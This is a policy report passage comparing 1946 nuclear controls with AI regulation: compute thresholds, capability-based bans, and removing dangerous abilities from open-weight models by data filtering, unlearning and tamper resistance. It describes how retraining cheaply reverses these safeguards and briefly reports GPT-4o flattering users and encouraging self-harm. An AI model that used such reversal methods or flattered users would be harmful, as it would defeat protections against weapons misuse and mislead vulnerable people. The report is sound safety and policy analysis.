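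AI is also a general-purpose technology, and private companies build most of it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that in the 1940s states controlled and paid for nuclear technology, and that its economic value was unclear. If the Board had drawn its line too strictly, it would mainly have delayed power stations that nobody had yet built, whereas an overly strict line today would take working products away from people who use them.

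The line is harder to draw for AI than for uranium because the same AI capability can serve both harmless and harmful uses. Ordinary power stations run on uranium far too dilute for a bomb, so a regulator can allow that fuel and forbid richer material. But an AI model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the engineer who wants to fix them and the criminal who wants to break in.

AI also has no known physical threshold like the one for uranium. Specialists disagree about the exact percentage of enrichment, but they agree that uranium below some level cannot explode. Developers learn what an AI model can do mostly by testing it after training, and a test can miss an ability that a more persistent user later brings out.

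Zaidi and Dafoe describe two other differences between nuclear weapons and AI that affect how long any line would last. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a more capable AI stops being worth having, so governments and companies will keep wanting to cross the line. In 1946 everyone also knew what the bomb had done to two cities, while the accident risks of AI are subtler and understanding them depends more on theory. People who disagree about what they are trying to prevent will find it hard to agree on which systems are dangerous.

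### Counting operations instead of kilograms

The Board began its controls with uranium ore because every route to a bomb needed it. Many proposals for AI begin with advanced chips for a similar reason, as Hatz notes. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, often for months, and the developer has to plan the work in advance. Lawmakers therefore usually measure models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

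A compute threshold is closest to the Board's test of quantity. The Board's other test, denaturing, is more like trying to remove dangerous abilities from a model.

The usual estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

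A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Two Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in July 2024 are roughly these sizes.

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute to draw the line. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model then counts as one "with systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. One is to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it has been met, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

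The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its line ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. But the law sets no particular safety standard, as an analysis for the California State Assembly explains.

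Proposed treaties set lower thresholds. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs above 10²² FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Monitoring would begin under the draft treaty |
| 10²⁴ | The draft treaty's ban would begin |
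| 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Model with 70 billion parameters |
| 10²⁵ | EU regulators presume systemic risk |
| 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Model with 405 billion parameters |
| 10²⁶ | California's law begins to apply |

The limit in the draft treaty is a hundredth of California's. No measurement could show which limit is right, because the institute wants to stop anyone from building stronger models, while California wants the leading companies to be more open about theirs.

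A model's danger also depends on its training data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

### How strong models end up below the line

In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, and reported that it performed about as well as its 405-billion-parameter predecessor on many tests. By the estimate above, the computation Meta used to reach much the same abilities had fallen from well above the European line to below it in five months. Most of the improvement came from better methods in the later stages of training.

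The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, also from December 2024, is a more striking case. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a version further trained in step-by-step reasoning, which roughly matched one of OpenAI's best models in mathematics and programming.

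The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. European negotiators agreed on their threshold in December 2023. If the trend has continued, a model equal to one that took 10²⁵ FLOP then would take around 4 × 10²³ in December 2026, or about one twenty-third as much.

That figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which would make the reduction in compute over three years between sixfold and about 150-fold. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and other abilities may have improved at different rates. But even a sixfold reduction would let a developer stay under the European line with a model that would have needed well over that much compute in 2023.

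METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). If AI systems also speed up the search for cheaper training methods, a fixed threshold will go out of date sooner than the older trend implies.

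Distillation is another way to stay under the line. A developer has a strong model produce answers, often with its reasoning, and trains a weaker model to imitate them. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's models. The training took only 26 minutes on 16 chips, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is a few millionths of the computation behind the model they started with. The resulting model beat an early OpenAI reasoning model on competition mathematics.

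A new student model can thus benefit from a teacher trained with a lot of computation while its own computation total stays small. California's definition counts the computation used for fine-tuning and other changes a developer makes to an earlier model, but does not mention the computation used to train a separate teacher. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that, under the July 2025 guidelines, a smaller variant of a larger model still counts as general-purpose if the larger one did. The variant therefore remains subject to the law's basic rules, but this alone does not put it in the systemic-risk class.

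Developers can also improve a model's results after training by letting it work longer on each question. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters that writes 1,000 tokens uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering, it uses fifty times as much, though its training compute is the same. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their model's score on one mathematics competition from 50% to 57% just by making it reason for longer. A user with enough chips can therefore get better results from a model than its regulator expected from its training compute.

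Limits on uranium enrichment have a similar weakness, because how quickly owners could make a bomb also depends on their centrifuges. The chips available to users matter in the same way for AI, but neither the European nor the Californian threshold accounts for them.

### The case for a rough first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds know most of this. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute initially to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what safety measures a model needs. Compute is practical for this purpose because a company can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it against the chips and electricity used. A threshold also exempts nearly all small businesses and university laboratories without anyone having to test their models.

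Timing may be the best of these advantages, because a developer has to reserve computing resources well ahead, while a model can't be tested until it exists. As Pinsent Masons explains, the AI Act relies on this where it states that providers should know before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold.

European law is fairly close to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. A company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, given its capabilities. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Regulators can consider factors such as the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). An efficient or distilled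 model could therefore still come under the stricter rules.

But the Commission can designate a model only if it knows about it, and when the filter misses a model, its maker has no duty to report it as a systemic risk. Flagging a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, but if the filter misses a dangerous one, perhaps nobody outside the company will look at it until something goes wrong.

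California has less protection against this. A model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP is outside the law's definition, however capable it is. The law encourages developers to report serious incidents involving such models but does not require it. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the leading edge, might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another law.

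The argument for using a compute threshold as a filter is persuasive as long as people remember that the threshold is only a filter. American regulators kept the 20% limit for uranium but dropped the quantity limit that once accompanied it. Officials and companies could similarly forget the limits of a compute threshold and treat every system below it as safe.

### Who can move the line

The Board expected its line to move but never decided who would move it. Both of these laws address that question in very different ways.

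| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Issues a legal act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Passes a new law, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| California's SB 1047, as a committee proposed to amend it | A state Frontier Model Division | Updates the definition itself, from 2027 |

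Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to change the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add other measures of capability.

Better hardware and better algorithms are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions. If the threshold is meant to cover only the leading companies, better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the threshold, just over two years after the release of the first, OpenAI's GPT-4. Better algorithms let a company build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to cover models that reach a certain level of danger.

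The European Commission has described the purpose of its threshold as continuing to single out the most advanced models, which suggests that the threshold should rise over time. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, do not raise their limit for plutonium as the largest stockpiles grow. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024 still has that ability when a better model comes out in 2026. It may do less additional harm if governments and companies have used the time to prepare, or if people can already get the same help elsewhere, but someone would have to check that before taking the model off the list.

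The Commission has so far not changed the threshold, which was still 10²⁵ in the text of the law as of 27 July 2026.

Each year California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the law's definitions, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents this review mainly as protection against the law spreading to too many developers as computing gets cheaper. The legislature's own finding about smaller companies suggests the opposite worry, that the law will cover too few. The department can recommend a change in either direction, but the definitions change only if the legislature passes a bill and the governor signs it.

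An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, came closer to the European approach. A committee proposed letting a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and gives no state body the power to change it.

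The European system can probably respond faster, since the Commission does not have to reopen the whole law. It also gives officials a good deal of power over companies that have already invested in a model. Lawmakers can reasonably want to avoid that, but their threshold may then be out of date for much of the time it is in force.

### A ban based on what systems can do

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a federal law that sorts AI systems by their abilities. It would ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and have that department supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from existing systems.

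*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. They also include systems that someone could easily modify to meet the first criterion, as the Board did with convertible reactors. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

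The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. A system with any one of these traits is banned, and the ban covers possessing or funding such a system as well as building one.

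This approach avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. It covers a small model that can help design a biological weapon, whether its developer trained it from scratch, distilled it from another model or found a training method that needs less compute.

The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would outlaw AI systems already in use. It quoted the sponsors' press release, which stated that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. The magazine noted that a system that automates the research qualifies even if it is debatable whether AI has "greatly" accelerated that research. It also complained that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

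The objection is right about the bill's text. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported. The bill would spare narrow systems, such as one that only reads X-rays, but it would still cover a general-purpose model with one of the listed traits, even if a hospital's software runs on it. The sponsors may well want to stop today's leading systems, since they also propose a pause, but in that case the bill would recall existing products as well as guard against future ones.

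A recall would be very hard to enforce against open-weight models. If a model that thousands of people had downloaded turned out to have a listed trait, each of them would possess a banned system. The Board never explained how to recall even a reactor, which is easier to locate than copies of a model.

The list also needs thresholds. Almost any language model can deceive people in the sense that it can write a convincing lie on request, so a useful rule would have to specify how well, how often and under what test. The Board had likewise used the word "effective" without specifying a threshold.

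Casar has since suggested a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. He thinks it might attract Republican support. According to Reason, the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The shorter bill would therefore need a definition that distinguishes a system that designs its successor from one that helps a programmer find mistakes.

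### The other bills before Congress

Three more bills, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026), would leave it largely to a regulator in the Commerce Department to separate ordinary systems from dangerous ones. The regulator would set up a system for testing advanced models and could block those it found dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill that based a developer's duties on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and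 a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.

Testing each model is slower and more expensive than counting operations, but it comes closer to measuring what people are worried about. It also lets the regulator change its tests without a new law. But it makes the rules less predictable, and a company could spend a great deal on a model before learning that it is not allowed to release it.

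Under the SAFE AI Act, regulators could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Unlike a fixed threshold, a limit on growth can work without anyone knowing in advance where the danger begins, but it needs a reliable measure of capability and honest progress reports from the company.

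Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At Epoch AI's estimated rate of improvement, the computation needed for a given result would fall nearly fivefold in that time. The Commerce Secretary would have the power almost immediately to issue emergency orders halting a model, but for the first 18 months would probably have to judge the danger without the new standards.

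## Removing dangerous abilities from AI models before release

If an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, its developer can keep it private or try to release a version that lacks this ability but still writes, programs and answers ordinary questions. The second option is the closest AI counterpart to denaturing. This comparison is this report's analysis, and AI researchers do not usually make it.

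Removal matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off such safeguards, so lasting protection has to be in the parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) cites a warning from Anthropic, which could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

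### Filtering the training data

A language model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Data filtering means removing documents about a dangerous subject before this stage begins. After pretraining, researchers measure how badly the model does on that subject, how well it does on everything else, and how much further training it would take to restore the missing ability.

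The leading experiment is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training each one took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/400 of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

The team drew up a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main collection. The stricter filter removed all the flagged documents. In the milder filter, a small AI classifier reviewed the documents flagged for the last part of training and cleared nearly half. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

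A public test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the team used multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no measurable loss in general knowledge, reading or common sense, so on these tests filtering came close to the Board's promise of "no essential loss".

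Further training can restore a removed ability, and the experiment measured how much of it the models could withstand. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on some 300 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards. Training on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge, which is useful in practice because many customers retrain open-weight models for innocent reasons.

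However, a filtered model can still use information supplied during use. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given each summary with its question. A model with a search tool could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model would add little. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not understand the results. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts search their own fields better than novices do. A model that lacks knowledge of a field may also search it less well, but they knew of no test of this in large models.

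The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests from almost anywhere. Hacking is harder to filter because attack and defence overlap so much. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering, tested on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, did not work, so the details of the filter matter.

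Developers can also filter training data by removing single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so the experiment removed medical content instead. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation, compared with about one thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, although today's leading models are far larger than any in the experiment.

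### Unlearning after training

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further so that it does badly on one subject, while a second objective protects its performance elsewhere. In a widely used method called RMU, the extra training pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted subject towards a random pattern. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts that activity in a similar way. Both cost much less than training a new model, and a developer can use them on a model whose danger became clear only after training.

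*Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breaking suppressed the unwanted knowledge about as well as filtering did. Unlike filtered models, the circuit-broken models failed the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. But retraining on the same encyclopedia articles, which had no effect on the filtered models, quickly undid the circuit breaking. Combining circuit breaking with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but no combination withstood further training together with documents supplied in the prompt.

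Other unlearning methods have a similar record. According to Casper and colleagues, the developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best last several hundred training steps and many fail within dozens. The few that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Unlearning, which is applied after a model has been trained, probably hides dangerous knowledge in the parameters more than it removes it. It therefore resembles denatured plutonium, in which the plutonium-239 was still present and usable. Filtering the training data is more like diluting uranium, because someone has to put back what is missing.

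### Training a model to resist modification

Developers try to make the removal last by making models tamper-resistant. In one approach, the developer simulates hostile retraining during training and adjusts the model's parameters to make the simulated attack less effective. Casper and colleagues note that each such method has prepared models for only a narrow class of attacks.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on false biology, expecting false information to be harder to correct than missing information. This training did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of unwanted knowledge. They suspect that reading biology-like text made the models better at guessing the answers.

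Glarou and Jaggi reported a more promising result in *DETER* (November 2026). They filtered medical documents out of the training text and, at regular intervals during pretraining, adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting some of those documents. They compared this with other methods on models of about a billion parameters. The table shows how much each method raised error compared with an unfiltered model. It also shows how much further training each model needed to match the unfiltered one at predicting medical text, as a multiple of what plain document filtering required.

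| Method | Rise in error, medical questions | Rise in error, biology questions | Further training to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Removing tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning (RMU) | 4.69 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 20 |

A developer looking only at the medical column would choose unlearning, which is among the easiest safeguards to reverse and damages biology performance the most. Tests of the model as delivered can therefore favour the wrong safeguard. Suppression did much better, and its advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest.

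Even with the twentyfold increase, undoing the suppression took only about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly 0.01% of the text used to train the model. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the retraining well beyond that point, suppression still beat document filtering on medical questions but no longer did better than token filtering.

Measurements of tamper resistance also differ between studies. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering took 13 times as much retraining to undo as RMU, while Glarou and Jaggi's figures give a ratio of about 1.5. Differences in model size and set-up may explain this. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests, applies it to 21 open-weight models, and describes the field's lack of realistic and reproducible evaluation as a crisis. A regulator cannot yet check a claim of tamper resistance against a standard measure, as it can with uranium enrichment.

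### What developers do now

Casper and colleagues looked at the published documents for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. The documents for six families mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training models to resist tampering. Only OpenAI reported testing what happened when someone retrained gpt-oss to cause harm. Developers may do more than they report, but outsiders have no evidence of it.

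OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes that test, in which the company retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its high-risk level for biology. This is a sensible way to judge a release, because it considers the worst version that a user might make. But the test justified releasing gpt-oss because the model was too weak to be very dangerous even after retraining, which is harder to argue for each stronger model.

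Practice in late 2026 is uneven. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for another open-weight model, describes filtering out personal data and sexual content, along with safety training after pretraining. It leaves filtering for individual harms to future work. In December Amazon (2026) released its open-weight model Ergo and promoted customers' freedom to customise it with their own data. Customers have good reasons to want that freedom, but it also lets users recover abilities that were removed.

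Some developers have cited filtering as a reason that open release is acceptable, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). How well filtering holds up therefore matters, because it supports the decision to release, much as denaturing supported the decision to leave power reactors to nations.

### The cost of reversal

The best evidence on the drawbacks of filtering training data comes from a study of protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as language models learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict the effects of mutations, and developers usually release them with open weights. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data that excluded proteins from viruses, and reported the results in *The Effectiveness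 and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Several of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body that also took part in *Deep Ignorance*.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The gap widened as the models grew. In the largest model, most of the loss came from one viral family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none. Further training restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing and slightly reduced performance on other proteins.

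Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could also reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100, whereas the cheapest centrifuge plant Kemp considers would cost $20 million. The contrast is similar when the work of reversal is compared with the work that went into the original product.

| Starting point | Work to reverse the safeguard, as a share of the original work |
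|---|---|
| Weapon-grade uranium diluted to 5% | 33% |
| Weapon-grade uranium diluted to 20% | 11% |
| Filtered protein model, 3 billion parameters | 0.2–0.4% |
| Filtered language model, 6.9 billion parameters | About 0.06% |

The uranium figures come from the formula for separative work, and the AI figures come from the amount of training before and after release. Even dilution to just under 20%, which critics consider too weak, preserves a far larger share of the work than filtering does.

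In the protein study, the cost of retraining rose at least roughly in proportion to model size between 650 million and 3 billion parameters. If it kept rising in proportion, retraining a model with 300 billion parameters would cost something like $5,000 to $8,000. That is a guess based on small models, but the cost would have to rise much faster to deter a serious group.

An attacker needs good training material as well as computing power, and O'Brien and colleagues think the material may be the real obstacle. The harmless documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material might be harder to assemble because it takes rare expertise. Such material is like an enrichment plant in that an attacker must have it to defeat the safeguard, but once someone has made it, others can copy it at almost no cost.

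Denaturing was also meant to hinder governments, which could build factories to reverse it. A government can train its own AI model, so removing an ability from a public model mainly hinders individuals and small groups. For them, the few thousand dollars, technical skill and hard-to-find data needed to restore the ability may be a real barrier. Removal can therefore be worthwhile even if the protection it gives would be useless against a state.

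### Warning time

Retraining an AI model gives no signal comparable to the shutdown of a power reactor. Retraining the largest protein model took 12 to 20 hours on a single advanced chip, and the owner of such a chip needs nobody's permission to do this. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have retrained to disable safeguards. Those models are known because their makers shared them, which a person planning an attack would have no reason to do.

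Someone who restores a model's dangerous abilities must still obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory to make a weapon, which takes time and may attract attention. The danger is less immediate than with uranium, because a government that has enriched its uranium again has completed one of the hardest steps towards a bomb. But this delay comes from biology and from controls on laboratories and suppliers, so it would exist even if the developer had removed nothing from the model.

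Governments get more useful warning before an open model appears, because leading closed models usually reach a new ability first. *TamperBench* puts the lag of open models at only several months, though Amazon's comparisons suggest that the lag varies by field. On a programming test, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra scored 71.2. On a test of scientific computing, Kimi scored 35.7 and Astra scored 67.9. If a closed model turns out to be dangerously good at biology, officials have until open models catch up to tighten other controls. Filtering could lengthen that period if it works on models of that size, which nobody has yet shown in public.

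### Whether anyone can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could not take back those copies even if it stopped offering the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, likewise treats release as irreversible.

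Mistakes are much easier to recover from with uranium than with AI models, because a reactor uses up its fuel, while a model does not wear out. If someone discovers five years after release that a filter missed something important, the developer can correct the next model but not the one already released.

A developer can reduce this risk through staged deployment. It first offers the model through its own servers, watches how people use it, and publishes the parameters only if it finds no serious problems. The long wait for reactor fuel was a similar safeguard in the Board's plan. None of the language-model developers in Casper and colleagues' survey reported releasing its model in stages.

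A developer could also make two models at once. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the parameters during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted researchers. Biologists would lose less than they would under filtering, and the developer could still withdraw the dangerous version.

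### Whether outsiders can check the claim

Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and try to restore the abilities its developer removed. This is a clear advantage over the plutonium of 1946, which no outsider could obtain or test. The AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* counts such widespread testing among the benefits of open release.

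O'Brien and colleagues made their work easier to check by publishing their filtered models alongside the unfiltered one. They also reported the time and equipment their retraining took, so other researchers could estimate the cost of reversing the safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues published their estimate 14 months later. Comparable figures for plutonium took three decades to enter public debate.

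Governments can also test models from countries they do not trust, whereas the Soviet delegate in 1946 had no such chance to test denaturing. In July 2026 British and American officials published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on whether models could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

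Such tests can refute a claim of safety more easily than they can confirm one. The safeguard has failed if any tester restores the ability, but even if several testers cannot, a more skilful one may still succeed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this about their own attacks. In biology, researchers also have to use harmless stand-ins and keep some material private. *Deep Ignorance* withheld its collection of filtered documents for this reason, so part of the evidence is still not public, as was the case in 1946.

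Outsiders also have difficulty confirming what a developer left out of its training data, which most companies do not publish. Cryptographers have designed proofs that would let a company show it had excluded certain documents without revealing the data it used. Casper and colleagues judge that these proofs still take far too much computation for a large model. For now, outsiders can test how a model behaves after release, but they usually have to rely on the developer's account of how it was made.
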